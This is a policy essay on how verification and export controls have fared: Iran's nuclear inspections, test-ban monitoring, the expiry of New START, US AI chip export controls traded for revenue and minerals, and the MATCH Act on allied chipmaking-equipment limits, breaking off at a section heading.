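In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor its enrichment plants continuously and watch the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the extra cost of inspection at $10.6 million a year and noted that some members of Congress wanted to block the money.

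President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He wanted stricter terms, including limits that didn't expire and restrictions on Iran's missiles. His complaint about the expiry dates was reasonable, since several of the main limits would have ended within 10 to 15 years. IAEA reports had found Iran within those limits, but the United States reimposed its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that did business with Iran.

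Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, hoping that Europe would preserve enough trade to make the deal worth keeping. Britain, France and Germany wanted to do so, and in January 2019 they created a company, INSTEX, to settle trade without sending money to or from Iran. A European buyer of Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold something to Iran, and an Iranian counterpart would arrange the matching payments between companies in Iran.

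INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies in March 2020, and its owners closed it three years later. The payment mechanism could work, but large European companies had far more to lose in the American market than they could earn in Iran. The European governments replaced Washington's political support for the nuclear deal but could not replace the economic benefit Iran had received for complying. This fits Heinkelmann-Wild's finding that institutions fare worse where the United States is indispensable or obstructs them.

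Iran abandoned the nuclear deal's limits in stages from May 2019. It exceeded the permitted stockpile and enrichment level that July and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors nevertheless kept their wider access under the Additional Protocol until February 2021, nearly three years after the American withdrawal. Iran then stopped applying the protocol under a law its parliament had passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist.

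Some cameras continued recording, but Iran held the footage and promised to hand it over only if the parties revived the deal. In September 2021 the Western powers dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reported. They gave up the rebuke to keep some access. The IAEA's Board later rebuked Iran in June 2022, and Iran removed 27 cameras.

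### Sanctions return, inspectors don't

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. Iran's failure to explain the traces can't be blamed simply on the American withdrawal.

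Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

The Europeans still had one strong means of pressure, a procedure known as snapback. A participant in the 2015 deal could complain of a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't stop the sanctions from returning. When the Trump administration tried to use snapback in 2020, nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise its claim because the US had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, used snapback in August 2025, shortly before it was due to expire.

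The sanctions returned in late September. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), six reinstated resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment. But Russia and China rejected the reinstatement as invalid. The United States had also used its strongest financial sanctions against Iran in 2018, while Iran was complying, so it had less left to threaten when Iran stopped.

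Reimposing sanctions also put inspectors' access at risk. Before the sanctions returned, Iran had threatened to suspend its recently renewed cooperation with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback*. But the IAEA (2025) confirmed in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, though they still had no access to the bombed ones.

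A new war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the conflict, and had since managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any new measures.

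By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Bushehr was the only place they had visited in the last quarter. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but can't check. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that inspectors still don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the day Israel attacked.

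Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. The four Western governments replied that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. Both arguments have some merit. The attacks made inspection dangerous, but they didn't end Iran's legal obligation to account for its uranium.

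In favor of American policy, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, which no inspection could have done, and probably set back Iran's ability to produce more enriched uranium. But the outside world now knows much less about the material Iran already had, and coercion had not produced a replacement deal by November 2026.

The American withdrawal in 2018 therefore only partly explains why inspectors lost access. It removed Iran's main reason to keep to the limits. Inspectors lost their wider rights later, amid a dispute over sanctions and an assassination, and lost access to the most important sites through war.

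### Sensors without a treaty

The monitoring network for nuclear tests has done much better, although its treaty has never come into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, though it said it would keep its stations running.

An organisation in Vienna has meanwhile built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. Seismic stations detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and other sensors record very low-frequency sound. Air samplers detect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's first test in 2006, seismic stations located the blast within hours, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces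 of radioactive xenon consistent with it. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests.

Governments have reasons to keep the network going. It shares its data with every country that signed the treaty, and its seismic readings also help with tsunami warnings. The United States gets readings from places where it would struggle to put its own instruments. It has paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, so the network doesn't show how verification would work without American money. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed cutting almost $200 million from the account that funds this contribution and US voluntary payments to the IAEA, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 22*.

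The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can demand one until the treaty comes into force. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration decided to keep paying for the sensors but not for work on these inspections. It valued the data but had no intention of seeking ratification.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that the network can't always determine the cause of small events without access to the site. American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that it couldn't determine their cause from these data alone. The network can reliably detect nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Inspectors might have settled the matter by looking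 for radioactive gas or signs of tunnelling, but they had no right to enter the site.

### American and Russian warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the host country covered to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons or changed their status.

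In 2020 the first Trump administration bargained over renewing the New START treaty. It refused a simple extension and demanded broader limits, at first insisting that China join. Under this pressure, Russia offered in October to freeze its total number of warheads for a year, including short-range weapons that the treaty didn't cover, but the two governments could not agree on how to verify the freeze. President Biden then extended the treaty for five years without the extra conditions, using the only extension it allowed.

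Russia was the first to stop New START inspections by choice. The United States and Russia had both paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions made it harder for its inspectors to travel. In February 2023 President Putin suspended participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would still observe its numerical limits. Russia had linked nuclear inspection to an unrelated dispute, much as Washington has linked trade to immigration.

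The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, and offered to reverse these measures if Russia complied again. This was close to Axelrod's tit for tat, but it didn't restore cooperation, and each side knew less about the other. No other leader could step in, because only Russia and the United States could open their own missile bases to inspectors.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. Trump at first called it a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. He then called for a new and better treaty, and the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks. The talks may prevent misunderstandings, but they do not allow either side to count the other's warheads.

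Both countries can still use satellites to count missile silos, watch submarine bases and see bombers on runways. But satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so each side will have to plan for a wider range of possible warhead numbers on the other side. Either may add warheads as a precaution, even if the other has stayed within the old limits.

### When measurement outlasts the bargain

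In these cases, remote monitoring has usually lasted longer than inspectors' access to sites. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and satellites can observe a silo without anyone's permission. A sponsor that stops bargaining over a treaty may still want this information for itself. But inspectors need the consent of the state they are inspecting, and penalties usually require several governments to agree when they are imposed.

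The cameras in Iran are an important exception. They were measuring instruments, but they stood in Iranian buildings, so Iran could withhold the recordings or remove the cameras. Measurement is therefore likely to survive only if the inspected state can't easily interfere with it. An explosion is much easier to monitor from a distance than a small centrifuge hall or a data centre training an AI model, both of which give sensors far less to detect.

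Snapback is a partial exception, because it restored sanctions on Iran without American help. It could do so because the negotiators had settled the procedure ten years earlier and designed it so that no veto could block it. Other agreements could copy this. But governments and companies still have to apply a legal penalty, and Russia and China would not apply the sanctions on Iran.

Inspections can also outlast their sponsor's support when the inspected state has its own reasons to allow them. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s through a joint agency, because each wants to know that the other is not building a bomb.

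Syria is the clearest counterexample. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government worked with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They found large quantities of weapons that Assad's government had never declared. These inspectors had the access that inspectors in Iran lacked, but by November 2026 their organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The United States owed most of the missing money. By October it had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel (2026, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). If it had paid nothing more by November, its arrears made up about two-thirds of the gap.

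The sums are tiny for a large economy, and any of several governments could have covered them. Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), an Egyptian news report, says that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 that month. Both earmarked the money for particular projects, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) couldn't spend it on general running costs. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, and its head warned that it might have to suspend its activities from January 2027.

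## What happened to AI chip controls once they could be traded?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the United States repeatedly tightened its controls on AI chips and offered China no way to buy an exemption. The second Trump administration has since loosened them in return for money and minerals, then tightened them again. China still can't legally buy the newest American chips, so the controls have not ended. But Washington changed their terms six times in under twenty months, which makes them very hard to plan around.

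Most of the thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), which the EU also adopted. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000.

| Date | American action | Threshold | What Washington asked for in return |
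|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell advanced chips to China | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes per second | Nothing |
| October 2023 | Dropped the condition about links | TPP of 4,800, or less for some dense chips | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 | None published | Nothing |
| May 2025 | Declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | – | Nothing |
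| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | – | 15% of revenue |
| November 2025 | Suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | 50% ownership | A pause in Chinese controls on rare earths |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way to sales of the H200 | TPP below 21,000 | 25% of the chips' value |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and shipments to five more countries | Total TPP of 12 million for remote access | Nothing |

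### The controls before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, said the first two rules were meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the 2022 rule with versions for China that had the same computing power but slower links between chips. BIS restricted those versions a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was well under the limit. The H20 is weak at training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. Nvidia and BIS disagreed about where the limit should be, but neither suggested that China might offer something in return for loosening it.

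In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule divided countries into three groups. Nineteen low-risk destinations could import chips almost freely, 25 embargoed ones could get practically none, and everyone else could import up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

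On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported that the administration kept the older controls on China and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law.

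### Fifteen per cent of the H20

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the trade. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and supplier commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed its decision after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

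Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. According to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said in late August that Washington had published no regulation requiring the payment. She expected sales of $2 billion to $5 billion that quarter if restrictions eased, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million.

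H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million, according to BitcoinMiningStock's summary of the results, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Fifteen per cent of that is about $7.5 million. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and Observer described reports that Nvidia stopped making the chip after Beijing banned it. Kress told analysts in November that large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

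### The H200 and the route through America

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell China the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra (2026)). The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit set in 2023, though the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

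The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial, which meant it would normally refuse them. It now judges each case separately if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's chip has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have drawn the line around products the president had already agreed to sell.

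Exporters of chips such as Nvidia's H200 have to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. For each product, they can send China at most half the number of units they have shipped for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch before export.

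Washington collects the 25 per cent fee through a tariff, not through the licensing rule. The tariff, introduced at the same time as the rule, applies to imported chips that meet the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). Nvidia's chips are made mainly in Taiwan, and those bound for China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

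BIS also kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from any other country. It would normally refuse an H200 sent directly from Taiwan but might approve an identical one for the same buyer if it passed through American customs first. BIS may want the laboratories under American jurisdiction, but routing chips through the United States otherwise seems to add only revenue.

### Chips and rare earths

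The United States suspended a different control because China could hurt it. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. The following month, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea and agreed to a truce, under which the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and China suspended its new controls and a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

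The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China introduced the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, a threat is most powerful at this level of control.

The administration could fairly say that it got badly needed minerals by suspending a rule only a few weeks old. But it also showed Beijing that retaliation can get an American control suspended. That is probably a more damaging precedent than the revenue share, because Beijing can retaliate again without waiting for an American offer.

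### What reached China

Even after BIS had opened the way for the H200, Nvidia assumed in its August 2026 forecast that it would earn no revenue from Chinese sales of data-centre computing products (Nvidia). It then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reported. The government's 25 per cent share would have been at most $600 million.

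Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, says Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so Nvidia can't have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter. But the reports agree that Beijing was restricting imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

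On 17 November, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but gave no reason. Huang had left the post the previous week after reports of a relationship with a woman under investigation for possibly aiding Chinese intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Trump helped get Huang reinstated on 23 November. Much of the trade had depended on the relationship between Trump and Huang, which makes the control hard for other governments to rely on, as they are supposed to.

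### The case for selling

Huang argued that China has about half the world's AI researchers, and that their work should help make American technology the global standard. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another is slow and expensive. Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia therefore have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). In July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

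The best chip to sell for this purpose is better than Huawei's but well behind America's best, and the H200 is both. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that Trump has suggested Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after Hopper, could follow in two or three years. If BIS published a rule that China could buy chips two generations old, companies and allies could plan around it. Krasner would regard such a rule as a change within the regime. Instead, each approval has followed lobbying by Huang or a meeting between Trump and Xi.

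The plan also depends on China buying the chips. Washington had just cut off the H20 for three months, and Lutnick had told Chinese officials what the sales were for. By January 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

The administration's defenders could reply that the offer did little harm, since a chip that Beijing turns away doesn't help China's army. That argument works for most of the H200s, but Beijing could start accepting them at any time. The revenue is a much weaker argument, because even $600 million a quarter is trivial for the federal government.

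### Objections to the price

Some of the president's fellow Republicans objected. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned in August 2025 that a revenue share would give the government an incentive to approve sales. So far the payments have been too small to create much of an incentive. But the fee is hard to justify on security grounds, because a 25 per cent payment doesn't reduce any threat posed by an H200 in a Chinese data centre, and if the chip poses no threat, there is no security reason to control it.

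Kessler partly answered this objection by saying that controls should evolve with technology. A chip that was among the best in 2023 may matter less in 2026. That is a reasonable argument for moving the threshold, but it doesn't explain the fee. A partner that sees Washington relax a control for payment may also doubt that its own compliance will bring lasting security, as Axelrod's game suggests.

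The payments also have a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing licence applications. The administration could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay the 15 per cent, and that the 25 per cent is an import tariff. The second argument is stronger, although the government charges the tariff on chips that are only passing through the United States. Nvidia is the obvious company to challenge the payments in court, but it had little reason to sue because it wanted the sales.

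### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The administration took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule after dropping it.

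The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will assume the exporter knew it was over the limit.

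Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries already faced this requirement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving only preapproved entities are exempt. The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, partly to protect relations with friendly countries. It now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)).

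BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule restricting chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It now says the rule always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it advised firms that had read the rule differently to report themselves. But BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It had also supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS has a stronger legal case for restricting where a chip may go than for licensing the rental of computing power. Even so, companies can no longer assume that their past conduct complied with the rule.

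The administration was divided over the rule, which BIS described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia exports, according to an Associated Press report cited in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Asked about the divisions, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

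China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. This is some evidence for the administration's view that it can bargain with China and still tighten controls, though enforcement will test that view better.

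### More reason to build substitutes

China decided to build its own chip industry well before Washington made its chip controls negotiable. In May 2024 it launched its third state investment fund for semiconductors, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Washington's later decision to allow chip sales to China therefore can't have caused that investment. The sales were supposed to weaken demand for Chinese chips, but Beijing prevented that by discouraging imports.

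Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had American approval to buy H200s, but the Chinese government held back most of the chips. It behaved much as governments do in Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, where they keep out a foreign service that their own firms would still buy.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong suggest how much Beijing was willing to give up. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but the H200s would still have been a very large addition to China's supply. Beijing may also have been holding them as leverage in negotiations, or may have believed its own warnings about security.

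American unpredictability gave China a further reason to refuse. A company that builds a data centre around one supplier's chips needs replacements and compatible upgrades for years. Washington had stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within about three months, so any Chinese buyer had to expect another interruption. Stable sales might have kept more customers with Nvidia, as Huang hoped, while a lasting ban would have pushed them towards Huawei but left them without American chips in the meantime. Because Washington alternated between the two, Chinese buyers got some American chips but also had a strong reason not to depend on more.

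Nobody has yet measured how much extra Chinese investment this caused. Kress's remark about stronger competition is weak evidence, because Nvidia was lobbying for looser controls and had an interest in saying that Chinese rivals were catching up.

### Unpredictable, but not ended

The countries that the chip controls depend on still take part. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and US controls also apply to the chips that foreign factories make for them, so the United States needs other countries less than it did under CoCom. It does need allies for the controls on chipmaking equipment, and some of them now complain of a double standard.

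Compliance has been weaker. Many companies followed the rules as BIS then enforced them, but rented Chinese customers the same computing power that the rules kept out of China. Some third countries are starting to help close this gap. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The controls still partly work. Washington never approved sales of Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's two most advanced generations, to China. Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200 out. Remote access was probably the larger failure. The Vanguard USA reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At the autumn rate, licensed sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year.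 The forecast covers more than Chinese rentals, and Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. But if the forecast is even roughly right, far more computing power was at stake in other countries than in the sales that Trump and Huang negotiated.

The chip controls therefore passed the test of survival, though only narrowly on function. The new rule could still change considerably, because BIS is taking comments until 18 January 2027. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. The truce's tariff relief and China's pause on rare-earth controls expire on 10 January, and China's suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January. Both governments will therefore be bargaining over minerals and tariffs while BIS decides which of these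 data centres may keep their Chinese customers.

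## Are allies still following American controls on chipmaking equipment?

The Netherlands and Japan still enforce the limits on chipmaking equipment that they accepted in 2023, and the Netherlands has since tightened its own. They object to a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would give them a few months to match stricter American limits and then apply those limits to their companies directly. The Trump administration says the bill was not its idea. European governments had expected the bill to fail because the president was willing to make deals over chips.

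### Machines the United States can't replace

Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which gives the finest patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion scanners, pass the light through a layer of water to sharpen the pattern, and come mainly from ASML and Japan's Nikon. China has no equivalent for volume manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

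The large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in other steps, such as depositing, etching and inspecting thin layers of material, but none of them makes a scanner that could replace ASML's. If the Netherlands allowed sales to China, Washington could not keep scanners out by restricting American companies. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms in several of those steps, so Japanese sales could weaken American controls on those tools too.

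The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The ban began after a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. US law did not cover the machine because it had too little American content, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the order with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch let the export licence lapse after seeing an American intelligence assessment.

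In January 2023, the Biden administration reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict other advanced equipment. The three governments published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the most advanced immersion scanners in September. Neither rule named China, and each government kept the power to license its own companies. The arrangement had no treaty, like CoCom, but unlike CoCom it had no committee and gave no member a veto.

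### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US export law can apply to a machine that a foreign company builds abroad. One test is whether controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the machine's value. For most exports to China the threshold is 25 per cent, so a €60 million scanner with €6 million of such parts would fall below that threshold. Another test, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

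In October 2023, the United States began requiring licenses for some DUV scanners with any American content going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The rule covered two older ASML models. In September 2024, the Dutch government added both to its own control list and took over their licensing. A few months later, the United States extended the direct product rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other partners.

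That was fairly mild coercion. The Dutch knew exactly what would end the American claim, and they regained their authority by adopting a control close to those they already had. The MATCH Act uses the same method to obtain much more.

### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill with another Republican and two Democrats.

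Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), officials would list the equipment that China can't make well enough, or in large enough volumes to meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other restricted countries. The list would include DUV immersion scanners in any case. American diplomats would then ask allied governments to refuse licences for this equipment throughout China, except at existing foreign-owned factories. They would also ask allies to refuse licences for a much wider range of goods, and for servicing, at the factories of Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other Chinese companies.

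If an ally didn't impose the controls by the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply them to that ally's exports itself. The House committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time but leaves American officials less choice.

| Provision | Senate bill | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|
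| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers US controls on an ally's firms | Officials certify that the ally has not matched, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security | Officials do not certify that all allies have matched |
| Expiry of the law | None | After five years |

An administration that disliked the Senate bill could decline to certify that diplomacy had failed, and the bill has no provision for that case. The House version closes that loophole. Under both versions, the United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, and would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

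The bill would also extend American jurisdiction to far more machines. It covers any foreign product that has any American content or contains a chip "presumptively designed or produced, directly or indirectly," with American technology. Modern chipmaking equipment contains many chips, most of which are made with some American software or tools. A company can escape a 25 per cent threshold by replacing some American parts, but under this definition it might still be covered after replacing nearly all of them.

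By August, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the MATCH Act (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last senior lawmaker to approve its inclusion in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Dutch news report *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (Dagblad010, 2026) said a vote was expected in mid-December and described the MATCH Act as almost certain to pass as long as it stayed in the package.

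Negotiators made one significant concession. Allied companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban, according to Eastland. This protects some of ASML's business but also gives discretion back to the administration. The administration could then trade permission to maintain a scanner in Shanghai, as it did with permission to sell the H20 and H200 chips.

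### The sponsors' case

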